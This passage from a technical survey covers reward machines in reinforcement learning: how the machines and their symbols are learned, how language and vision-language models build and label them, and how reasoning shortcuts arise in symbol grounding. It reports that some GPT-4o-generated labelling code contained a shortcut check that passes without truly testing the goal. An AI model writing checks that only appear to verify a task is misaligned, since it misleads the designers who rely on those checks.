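The rewards still give some evidence about the machine state. In the grid, a step from the empty cell onto the pickaxe earns 1 on some walks and 0 on others, so the two steps must start in different machine states. Hyde and Santos (2024) call this a reward conflict in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. Their agent collects episodes with conflicts, and an integer program searches for a machine that explains them all. The search begins with two machine states and adds another whenever no solution exists. Among the solutions, it favors machines in which few distinct steps cause a change of state, and these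 steps take the place of propositions.

In the office grid, the agent learned to act optimally in all four tasks. Total solving time ranged from 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee to about 12,000 seconds for visiting four rooms in order. When the task was to deliver coffee and mail, collected in either order, the learned machines had an average of 3.2 states instead of four, because the agent sometimes found one order and never tried the other. Intermediate rewards greatly reduced solving time. A task about cooking and eating breakfast took 4.4 seconds to solve with a reward at each stage and 1,103 seconds when the whole reward came at the end.

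The method has to recognise when two steps are identical, so it needs a finite set of states and actions. With camera images, it would rarely find two identical steps.

### Making every matrix learnable

Umili and colleagues' Neural Reward Machine can process images, but someone has to write the task's transitions and rewards into its matrices. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili start with random matrices instead and train them together with the grounder. The belief update and the loss stay the same.

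Learning the reward machine as well gives the system more ways to fit a reward. On the third move of the six-move walk, the agent steps onto the door and receives R₂, the reward for having visited two items. If the machine were fixed, the system could improve its prediction only by changing how it labels the images. Now it can also change which machine state the current label leads to, or which reward is assigned to that state.

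The designer still has to choose the number of symbols and machine states, but the number of different rewards comes from experience. Dewidar and Umili used five symbols, the correct number for the grid, and tried both 5 and 30 machine states. They acknowledge that a designer often wouldn't know the correct number of symbols.

They tested the method on eight tasks in the map and image versions of the grid, with five runs per task, and compared it with a recurrent network also trained with A2C. The learnable machine generally earned more reward, and the gap was again largest in the tasks with forbidden items. The results were similar for coordinates and images, and for 5 and 30 machine states.

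The last result is odd because one task was to visit three items in any order, which requires eight states in a discrete machine. Perhaps the agents mostly used one order. The belief could also have stored extra information, since a list of five probabilities can take far more than five values. The experiments measured only the agents' rewards, so they don't show whether the trained matrices describe the task in a form a person could read. They also didn't include an agent with the correct machine, which would have shown how much performance the agent loses by having to learn it.

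### From probabilities to a discrete machine

Each row of a transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next machine state for one current state and one symbol. Softmax computes these probabilities from learned scores, each divided by a temperature τ. Suppose the scores for three possible next states are 2, 1 and 0.

| τ | Probabilities of the next state | Chance of the likeliest transition six times in a row |
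|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | almost 100% |

As τ approaches 0, each row approaches a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which represents a deterministic transition. The same happens to the reward matrix and the grounder's output.

In earlier work on learning automata from labelled strings, Umili and colleagues started the temperature τ at 1 and multiplied it by a constant below 1 after every pass through the data. Starting with a low temperature can stop the network from learning properly, and if τ stays at 1 and the matrices are rounded at the end, the rounded machine may behave differently from the trained one. With gradual cooling, the rounded and trained machines were equally accurate once τ fell to about 0.8. A standard algorithm then merged states that behaved identically. The final number of states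 tended to be close to the correct one, even when the designer had allowed far too many.

The symbols were given in those experiments, but Dewidar and Umili had to learn them along with the reward machine. They kept τ at 0.5 throughout, which makes the probabilities sharper but doesn't force them to 0 or 1. Because they never lowered τ, it's unclear whether gradual cooling would work as well when the grounder and the machine have to learn together.

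### Recovering a machine from an expert's behaviour

The learner doesn't even need rewards if it can study an expert. On the six-move walk, an expert standing on the lava goes left the first time and right the second time. The cell is the same, so the expert must be at a different stage of the task each time.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, build a method on this observation. They had already solved the problem for known labels in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (2025). The new method receives the probability of each state transition under each action, an upper bound on the number of machine states, and the expert's action probabilities after every history up to a certain length, but no labels, rewards or machine states. The expert must follow the unique optimal policy for an objective that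 rewards both success and some randomness in its actions.

If two histories end in the same environment state but the expert's action probabilities there differ, the histories must lead to different machine states. The method collects such pairs of histories and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. The solver chooses a label for every environment state and a transition for every combination of machine state and label. Existing methods can then infer the rewards.

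The main theorem concerns how long the histories have to be. Let |S| be the number of environment states and u_max the upper bound on machine states. Any solution that separates all the required pairs of histories up to length

|S| × u_max²

also separates all longer pairs, so longer histories add no new information. To prove this, Shehab and colleagues run the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. At each step there is an environment state, a true machine state and a candidate machine state, and these have at most |S| × u_max² combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change where the history ends. Any mistake that shows up in a long pair of histories must therefore also show up in a short one.

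For a grid with 30 cells and at most eight machine states, the worst-case history length is 1,920, but histories of length 9 were enough in the experiments. The bound is finite only because the set of environment states is finite.

The method can recover the machine and labels only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two labelled machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history. The method therefore cannot recover a distinction that never affects the expert's behaviour. In the grid task, it could not tell the gem from an empty cell if the gem made no difference to what the expert did.

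### Choosing which histories to compare

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the method starts with short ones and selects longer ones carefully.

1. The solver finds many candidate machines that fit the short histories.
2. The method generates pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same environment state.
3. It prefers pairs on which the candidates are evenly split, with half predicting the same machine state for both histories and half predicting different ones.
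4. It looks up the expert's action probabilities after both histories. If they differ, every candidate that predicted the same machine state is wrong. If they agree, it rules out nothing, because an expert can act alike in two stages of a task.
5. It solves the problem again with the new constraints and moves on to longer histories, until the remaining candidates differ only in their names.

In one test task, a robot that sometimes slips had to patrol four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid. Both approaches in the table recovered the correct reward machine and the correct grouping of cells.

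| | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs that must lead to different machine states | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With the better of two settings, 29 of 30 runs ruled out all the wrong candidates by length 13. Randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates, compared with 36 equivalent correct ones. The time saving is smaller than the memory saving partly because solving the initial problem with short histories took 2,350 seconds. The solver also used only a sample of the 414 million pairs.

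The labelling function here is a table with one entry per cell, so it can't label a new image. The method also needs exact action probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate from many demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and suggest that pretrained vision models could later supply the labels.

### Formulas in place of labels

A labelling function also becomes unnecessary if the machine tests the observation directly. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, attach a formula, called a guard, to each transition. If the observation consists of the agent's column c and row r, a guard for the lava at (2, 3) could be

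c ≥ 2 ∧ c < 3 ∧ r ≥ 3 ∧ r < 4.

The machine takes the transition when the formula is true. Such a guard sets a lower and an upper bound on each number in the observation, and these bounds define a box.

When the agent has to learn the reward machine, it starts with a one-state machine and a guess about the reward. Whenever the actual reward differs from the prediction, the agent stores the episode. A solver then looks for both the smallest machine that predicts every stored reward and the bounds of the boxes. The user sets only the number of guards per machine state. Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one on all episodes that can occur, if boxes can express the true guards and the agent keeps seeing every possible sequence of states.

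They tested the method in the office grid, in a continuous version of it, and in a task where a car drives between two hills. It learned optimal policies in the discrete grid and good but not optimal ones in the continuous environments. In the continuous office, the learned bounds for one room were off by at most about 0.002. A network given the last 100 observations did much worse than the agents with a reward machine.

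These guards need observations in which each number means something, such as a position or a speed. Krug and Neider didn't test images. In the grid with fixed items, a guard could check whether the pixel in the middle of the lava cell has the agent's colour. But a box over the whole image has 24,576 bounds, two for each of its 12,288 numbers, which would make the solver's task far harder. If the lava moved between episodes, no fixed range of pixel values would mean "the agent is at the lava". An object detector could turn the image into coordinates first, but the detector would be another learned component that could make mistakes.

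### Example images as propositions

*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) learns both the propositions and the reward machine from demonstration videos. A pretrained vision network converts each frame into a list of features. Frames in which the robot has just completed a subgoal tend to look alike and occur often, so they form dense clusters. The frame nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype, and each prototype defines a proposition that is true when the current frame's features are close enough to the prototype's. The order in which the prototypes appear in the videos determines the reward machine's transitions.

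In five simulated block tasks, one to six demonstrations were enough to recover the correct reward machine, although the researchers tuned three thresholds for each task. Agents using these machines mostly learned about as well as agents with a handwritten machine and exact block positions. In one stacking task, they earned less reward. They sometimes got stuck because the machine didn't advance when the system failed to match a correct arrangement to its prototype.

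The method creates one machine state for each prototype, and recognising a prototype always leads to that prototype's state. This works for blocks because the image shows which ones are already in place. In the grid, both visits to the lava would lead to the same machine state, so the state would no longer record whether the agent had been to the door.

### Why the names remain open

Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe and then the door. The learner has symbols a and b for these two cells and ignores all other cells. The following two solutions give the same reward on every walk.

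| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol for the pickaxe image | a | b |
| Symbol for the door image | b | a |
| Machine gives the reward after | a, then b | b, then a |

With a known machine, the order would settle the names, but here the machine can change along with the labels. In general, take any renaming ρ of the symbols, and let L′(s) = ρ(L(s)) and δ′(u, σ) = δ(u, ρ⁻¹(σ)). Then

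δ′(u, L′(s)) = δ(u, ρ⁻¹(ρ(L(s)))) = δ(u, L(s)).

The machine passes through the same states under either naming, so neither the rewards nor the expert's behaviour can be used to tell the two namings apart, even with more data. For example, the patrol task has 36 solutions. The starting machine state and the label of one cell are fixed, which leaves six ways to name the other three machine states and six ways to name the other three labels.

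At best, the learned symbols differ from the true ones only in name. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies networks that learn both concepts and the rules for using them. It counts a solution as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one relabelling, and its rules reverse these changes. Such a solution also makes correct predictions on new combinations of concepts, but perfect accuracy on the training data doesn't guarantee finding one.

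In one example, a network must tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs never combine an even first digit with an odd second one. The network could learn 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing combination. Similarly, an agent that had always visited the lava before the door could learn a reward machine that requires this order. The machine's rewards would match the data perfectly, and renaming the symbols would not correct the error.

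### What a person has to add

A person needs to name a learned machine's symbols before they can read it. Suppose someone labels ten images of the agent at the pickaxe and ten at the door, and the grounder returns *a* for nine of the pickaxe images and one of the door images, and *b* for the rest. Reading *a* as "pickaxe" and *b* as "door" agrees with 18 of the 20 labels, while the opposite reading agrees with only two. With more symbols, a standard method called Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one assignment that agrees with the most labels. If *a* covers half of each group, neither name fits, and the person has to retrain the grounder.

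Baert and colleagues' prototypes make naming easier because each proposition comes with a picture. A formula such as c ≥ 2 ∧ c < 3 is also readable, but the reader needs a map to know that it refers to the lava. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) automate the naming for a related kind of machine, which guides a robot's actions instead of defining its rewards. After learning, a GPT model suggests names such as "Hold" based on representative examples from the clusters. A wrong name would mislead the reader but would not change the learned machine.

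Once the symbols have correct names, a designer can edit the machine. For instance, the designer can swap a and b on its transitions to require the door before the pickaxe. The agent then needs more training, because it learned its policy for the old order. Forbidding the gem takes more work if the original task ignored it, since the grounder may use the same symbol for the gem and the empty cells. The designer would have to label some images of the gem, train the grounder to tell them apart from the empty cells, and add a transition to a failure state.

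## Using language and vision-language models to build and ground reward machines

An agent that learns its symbols from reward must learn by trial and error what a door looks like. Pretrained models already encode much of this knowledge, and a language model can also turn a sentence such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door" into a reward machine. The labels are harder to get, and three recent systems obtain them in different ways. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write code that reads them from the simulator. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on labelled recordings. RM-VLM (Parac and Ardon) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to label images.

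| System | Source of the machine | Source of the labels | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | GPT-4o, with some human corrections | Python code by GPT-4o | the environment's reward plus the machine's |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | people, or GPT-4o and o3 in a separate test | a classifier trained on correct labels | the machine's, using the classifier |
| RM-VLM | people, or Gemma 4 in a separate test | Gemma 4, from images | the machine's, using Gemma's labels |

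### Code that reads the simulator

In ARM-FM, one model writes a reward machine from a description and a picture of the environment, and a second model criticises it. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person can take over as critic. GPT-4o then writes a Python function for each proposition. For example, the function for "the agent has the key" looks up which object the simulator records in the agent's hand.

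In one task, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a green square. The generated reward machine gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the square. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door, so the agent can't collect reward by repeatedly picking it up.

With machines like this, a deep Q-network came close to the maximum reward on three harder grid tasks. A plain deep Q-network, a deep Q-network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. None of the baselines received rewards for intermediate steps, so the results don't show how GPT-4o's machines compare with handwritten ones.

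The policy also receives a written instruction for the current machine state, converted into a vector. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar vectors, so the agent can reuse what it has learned. A single agent learning ten tasks at once needed both these vectors and the machine's rewards to keep a high success rate.

People corrected the machines in three of the seven sets of tasks. One machine had no transition for dropping a key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object but not to move it to its target until a person rescaled the rewards. The code can also contain shortcuts. A function named entered_goal_room returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, a test described in a comment as an "example check". A designer can spot this by reading the code. The functions also work only where the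 program can read the simulator's internal state.

### A classifier trained on labelled recordings

Li and colleagues avoid that requirement by training a classifier. Their first environment, GeoGrid, is an 8 by 8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. There are five propositions: the agent is at something red, green or blue, or at a circle or a triangle. They train the classifier on 5,000 random walks of 100 steps, with correct labels for every step. The agent then practises new tasks without external reward. It labels its own observations, updates the reward machine and trains on the resulting rewards.

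To provide feedback before the first transition, the method also learns from the recordings how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. For a formula φ, V_φ(s) is about γᵏ if the agent can make φ true in k steps. The value of state s in machine state u is then approximately

V(s, u) ≈ max V_φ(s) · (r + γv(u′)),

where the maximum runs over the transitions out of u, each with its own formula φ, reward r and next machine state u′. The number v(u′) estimates the value of the next machine state regardless of where the agent is. The changes in V serve as a shaping reward.

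Five propositions can form about 4.3 billion logically different formulas, but the method learns only ten values, one for each proposition and one for each negation. It estimates a formula's value by taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and", which is only approximate. Suppose the agent is one step from a red circle and one step from a blue triangle, but ten steps from the only red triangle. With γ = 0.97, the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.97, although the correct value is 0.97¹⁰, about 0.74.

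The table shows average returns over five runs. The whole-task model is a network trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for each complete task.

| Task | Full method | Without shaping | Whole-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: red, green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Loop: repeat that sequence | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Logic: all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
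| Safety: red, blue, then green, never a triangle | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Robot: hold up the red box | 1538 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot: reveal and lift the green box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-task model failed even though its designers knew the test tasks in advance. The recordings contained few successful examples of whole tasks but many examples of single propositions. In the robot environment, agents trained with the whole-task model earned high predicted rewards but almost no real ones. Agents trained with the full method learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one.

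Perception was easy in these experiments. The GeoGrid observations list the colour and shape in each cell, and the robot receives 78 numbers that give the positions of objects and its gripper. A handwritten function produced the labels, although people could have provided them instead.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and o3 to write reward machines for the four GeoGrid tasks, five times each. Both models succeeded every time, except that GPT-4o got one transition wrong in all five attempts at the Logic task, which needs a machine with about ten states and 18 transitions.

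### From a sentence to a machine in RM-VLM

RM-VLM needs neither code that reads the simulator nor a fully labelled dataset. It uses one model, Gemma-4-31B, as both its language model and its VLM. The model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one shared list of propositions. In all ten runs per task, the list covered every proposition the tasks required.

The model then splits each task into independent subgoals and writes a small machine for each, and a program combines the machines. For "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door", the model would write three machines with two states each, and the combined machine would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, as in the handwritten version.

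The split is important when subgoals can come in any order. When Parac and Ardon asked for a single machine for the whole task, the model failed in all ten runs on each of three robot tasks. With the split and propositions written by experts, it produced a machine equivalent to the reference in all 120 runs across 12 tasks. With the split and its own propositions, it did so in 114 of 120 runs. The other six machines were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once.

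The prompts contain a lot of expert guidance. For one environment, they include an instruction to add a failure transition for every object the agent picks up out of order. The 114 successes therefore measure how well the model can build a reward machine from a task description plus detailed advice.

### A belief that accounts for the labeller's errors

To label the images, the VLM answers a question about one proposition at a time, such as whether the agent's cell contains a red object. It also receives a description of the scene and two example images, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. GPT-4o had already done well at a similar task in a simple grid, but labels for robot scenes are less reliable.

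RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief over machine states, as Independent Belief Updating (IBU) does, but adds two kinds of information. The first is how often the VLM is wrong. For each proposition, the true-positive rate is how often the VLM detects it when it holds, and the false-positive rate is how often the VLM reports it when it doesn't. The second is a prior P(L | u), the probability that the set of propositions L holds when the machine is in state u. After the VLM returns the labels L̃, the new belief is

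ũₜ(u′) ∝ Σ ũₜ₋₁(u) · P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L),

summed over all u and L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the task in GeoGrid is to reach something red. Six of the 64 cells contain an object, the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.05. The VLM returns "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle", which can't be right because every object has a shape.

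| Actual contents of the cell | Prior | Chance of the label "red" alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58/64 | 0.0407 | 0.0369 |
| a red object | 2/64 | 0.0772 | 0.0024 |
| a green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 |

The probability that the agent has reached something red is 0.0024 divided by the total of 0.0393, or about 6%. If the VLM had returned both "red" and "circle", the probability would have been 84%. With a prior that treats all combinations of propositions as equally likely, "red" alone would have given 95%.

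The machine can also include physical preconditions. In the robot environment, the drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so the machine has a separate "unlocked" state. A false report of an open drawer then can't complete the task while the belief about the machine's state is still "locked".

The update still treats errors in successive images as independent. If the agent stayed on an empty cell and the VLM repeated the false label "red, circle", the belief would rise from 84% to about 97%.

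### Rewards and a faster classifier

The agent can't collect the machine's reward directly, because it doesn't know for certain which transitions have occurred. RM-VLM instead estimates how much reward the machine has given so far. For each machine state u, the number αₜ(u) is the expected total reward up to time t if the machine is now in u. The reward for a step is the change in the average of these totals, weighted by the belief:

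rₜ = Σ ũₜ(u)αₜ(u) − Σ ũₜ₋₁(u)αₜ₋₁(u).

If reaching something red gives a reward of 1, the label "red" alone gives 0.06 and "red, circle" gives 0.84. When the belief is certain, the formula gives the machine's own reward. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final estimate, so if a later image lowers the belief that the agent has succeeded, the agent loses the reward it received for the false detection. Unlike Prob-IRM's reward, which covers only success and failure, this one also works for machines that give rewards at several stages or on every lap of a loop.

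Most of the experiments used offline RL, which learns only from recorded episodes. The VLM labels the recordings once, and the agent can reuse the labels for every task. Labelling took 30 to 125 GPU-hours per environment. Calling the VLM at every step of a live episode would be too slow, so Parac and Ardon trained a small image network to reproduce its labels.

In GeoGrid, this network was more accurate than the VLM it learned from. About 5.5% of the VLM's positive labels were wrong, but the network made almost no errors, probably because the VLM's mistakes followed no pattern that the network could learn. When the VLM's mistakes are consistent, the network learns them too. In the robot environment, the VLM correctly judged whether the window was fully open in 59.0% of images, and the network did so in 58.3%.

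Agents that learned GeoGrid tasks from scratch with these classifiers did as well as agents using Ground-Compose-Reinforce with a classifier trained on correct labels.

### Results against judging the whole task

The main experiments compared RM-VLM with two methods that use the same VLM without a reward machine. One uses it to estimate how much of the whole task is complete in each image, and the other uses it to find the first image in which the whole task is complete. A third baseline imitates the recordings. In the robot environment, an arm operates a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. In the 3D room, the agent picks up coloured balls and boxes and has only a first-person view. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

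| Environment and task | Imitation | Whole-task progress | Whole-task success | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid, Loop* | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid, Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| GeoGrid, Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot, open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot, close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
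| Robot, cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Robot, cube in drawer and open window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 3D room, Sequence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3D room, Logic | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 3D room, Safety | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3D room, ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

*Completed laps as a share of the number achieved with oracle labels.

RM-VLM did best on every task. However, experts wrote the propositions, reward machines and priors for these runs, while the two whole-task methods received only a description of the scene and the task. The generation test suggests that Gemma could have supplied nearly all of what the experts wrote, but no experiment trained a policy with the reward machines Gemma generated.

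### Why one proposition at a time works better

The whole-task progress method comes from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024). It shuffles an episode's images before showing them to the VLM, because a VLM given them in order can assign higher progress to later images simply for coming later. But shuffling also removes the agent's history. On the six-move walk, the agent has visited one item the first time it stands on the lava and two the second time, but the images are identical, so no method that scores them without their order can get both right.

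Parac and Ardon measured this effect with the task "reach a triangle, then a circle". They used 200 episodes of optimal behaviour, in which progress should rise at every step. They then calculated the rank correlation between the VLM's progress estimates and the true order of the images, which is 1 for perfect estimates.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole task, ordinary images | 0.541 |
| Whole task, visited objects turn yellow | 0.878 |
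| Separate estimates before and after the triangle | 0.986 |

Marking visited objects in the image recovered most of the loss, so the VLM could judge progress when the image showed what had already happened. In the third method, the VLM's own labels determined when the agent had reached the triangle. A reward machine also stores which objects have been visited, but without changing the images.

A second test checked whether simpler questions also help. For the task "reach a red object or a triangle", which needs no memory, one question about the whole task scored about the same (0.931) as separate questions (0.944). The main benefit in GeoGrid therefore seems to come from the machine's memory.

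Memory can't fully explain RM-VLM's advantage, which was also large in the robot environment, where the image generally shows which subgoals are complete. Long tasks may cause another problem there. *RMTL* (2026) scores images by their similarity to a description of the goal, and reports that with a single description the reward barely changes for most of a robot task. So it describes several smaller steps and trains the agent to switch between them. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) also uses a language model to list subgoals and a VLM to check them, but it has no reward machine. Part of its reward depends on how far the agent's progress exceeds its previous best.

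### How much the label errors cost

To measure how much wrong labels reduce performance, Parac and Ardon trained the same agents with oracle labels. They also tested IBU and the Naive method, which treats every label as correct. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, where the VLM's labels were accurate, all four versions did about equally well. The success rates on the robot tasks were as follows.

| Robot task | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM | Oracle labels |
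|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer and open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The Naive and IBU agents used machines without the extra "unlocked" states, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the belief update from that of the preconditions.

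The VLM was right at least 97% of the time about the locks and the cube, but only 74.6% of the time about the drawer being open. For the window, it was right 59.0% of the time, which is worse than always answering "no" (63.9%). Closing and locking both the drawer and the window is the only task that requires the agent to detect that they are closed, and the only one where correct labels made a large difference. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark that uses VLMs to label predicates for planners, found a similar pattern in household scenes. Even the best model stayed below 90% accuracy on "open", "next to" and "reachable", but accuracy was higher on more clearly defined predicates such as "holding" and "inside".

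Switching to a different offline RL algorithm while keeping the same VLM labels raised success at closing and locking from 0.53 to 0.92 but lowered it on both cube tasks. The effect of label errors on success therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm. High success is also weak evidence that the labels are right, since VLM labels led to the same final success as oracle labels on both tasks that involve opening the window.

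In another test, the researchers randomly flipped correct GeoGrid labels. When each label had a 2% chance of being flipped on the Logic task, Naive had a wrong machine state in 46% of episodes. Success fell to 0.55 with Naive, 0.00 with IBU and 0.79 with the full belief. At a 5% flip rate, success was 0.16, 0.00 and 0.52, respectively.

### What people still provide

The belief update needs the VLM's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimated by comparing its answers with correct labels for some of the recordings. Rough estimates can be enough. When the true flip rate was 5%, assuming 2.5% did no harm, but assuming 10% left the belief so spread out that the agent learned nothing. A designer with no labelled recordings would have to guess these rates for every proposition.

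People also wrote the scene descriptions and questions, and supplied the example images. For the robot environment, they re-rendered the images with a transparent arm so it wouldn't block the view. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, the program that made the recordings had access to the correct reward machines and usually moved towards the next useful object, so the agents had many relevant examples to learn from. The researchers also chose the version of each trained policy with the highest true success rate in testing.

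RM-VLM's agents train on rewards that depend on the VLM's labels, so a consistent labelling mistake can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep the environment's own reward for success and use a VLM's judgements only to compute a shaping potential. Wrong judgements can then slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal. Their method requires a reliable signal that the task is complete. In the grid, a person or program providing that signal would have to recognise all three items and remember the earlier visits.

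## Why learned symbols can fit the data and mean something else

A grounder can predict every reward correctly even when its symbols have the wrong names, as in the earlier swap of "door" and "pickaxe". Before training, we can work out how many such mistakes a task allows and which would cause problems if someone reused the symbols for another task.

### Maps that leave the rewards unchanged

Let L be the correct labelling function, and suppose the grounder has learned to return α(L(s)), where α is a map from the set of symbols to itself. In the example above, α swaps "door" and "pickaxe" and leaves the other three symbols alone. For a string of symbols x, let α(x) be the string with every symbol replaced according to α, and let M(x) be the sequence of rewards that the machine gives on x. The map α fits the task if

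M(α(x)) = M(x) for every string x.

The identity, which maps every symbol to itself, always fits. Any other map that fits is a reasoning shortcut. Umili and colleagues call such a shortcut unremovable because the condition already covers every possible string, so no further data could rule the shortcut out. If the condition has to hold only for the strings in the training data, more maps may fit.

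Some shortcuts are renamings, in which every symbol still stands for one thing but at least two have the wrong names. A person can undo a renaming by correcting the names. Other shortcuts are collapses, in which the grounder gives two different things the same symbol, so correcting the names can't separate them.

A symbol is ungroundable through a task if some map that fits the task sends it to a different symbol. If no such map exists, the symbol is groundable, and a grounder that predicts all rewards correctly must use it as intended.

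### Reading bits from their parity

In a smaller example from image classification, each image shows two handwritten bits, and its label is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A network reads the bits, a fixed rule computes the label from them, and the training data contain only images and labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of reasoning shortcuts, describes a network that gets every label right with the following confusion matrix. Each row shows how the network reads images with the given bits.

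| True bits | Read as 00 | Read as 01 | Read as 10 | Read as 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a collapse because the network never classifies the first bit as 1, so two of the columns contain only zeros. A network that flips both bits would also get every label right, but that would be a renaming because its matrix would have one 100% entry in each row and column.

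The images 00 and 11 share a label, so the network may map each of them to either 00 or 11, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. The images 01 and 10 also have 4 possibilities, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The training data already include all four combinations, so more images would not rule out the shortcuts.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested how often training ends in a shortcut. They trained three neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, to predict the parity of three bits. In this task, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps from the true bits to learned bits fit the labels. The systems received the bits themselves instead of images, and the training data covered all eight combinations. For each system, they trained models until 30 predicted the labels almost perfectly,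 and all 30 had learned a shortcut. In a similar test with sums of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of such models had learned one.

When the models had to process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut in either test. For instance, a single network that reads three bits one at a time can't flip them all, because that would change the parity. The grounders for reward machines already label one image at a time, which limits the grid to 5⁵ = 3,125 candidate maps, one for each way of assigning five symbols to five symbols.

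### Counting the shortcuts in the grid

Suppose the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and the graded reward depends on how many of them it has visited. If every string of symbols can occur, the maps that fit the data are easy to count.

- The first visit to any of the three items raises the reward. The symbol for each item must therefore be "pickaxe", "lava" or "door", since only these advance the machine.
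- Visiting two different items raises the reward twice. If both had the same symbol, the machine would not advance the second time. The three items must therefore have three different symbols, which allows 3! = 6 arrangements.
- The gem and the empty cells never change the reward, so neither can have a symbol that advances the machine. Each can be "gem" or "empty", which allows 2² = 4 arrangements.

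Of the 3,125 maps, 3! × 2² = 24 fit, including the identity. Half of these 24 merge the gem with the empty cells. The table shows how this count changes with the task.

| Task | Maps that fit | Renamings | Collapses | Groundable symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three items in any order | 24 | 11 | 12 | none |
| Pickaxe, then lava, then door | 4 | 1 | 2 | pickaxe, lava, door |
| Three items in any order, never the gem | 6 | 5 | 0 | gem, empty |
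| Pickaxe, then lava, then door, never the gem | 1 | 0 | 0 | all five |

With a fixed order, only one symbol advances the machine at each stage, so each of the three items must keep its own symbol and the factor of 6 disappears. The gem and the empty cells still have no effect, so the factor of 4 remains.

Forbidding the gem removes the factor of 4 but leaves the three items interchangeable. A grounder that labeled the gem "empty" would now miss a violation, and one that labeled an empty cell "gem" would report a false one. With both rules in place, all five symbols affect the machine differently, and only the identity mapping fits.

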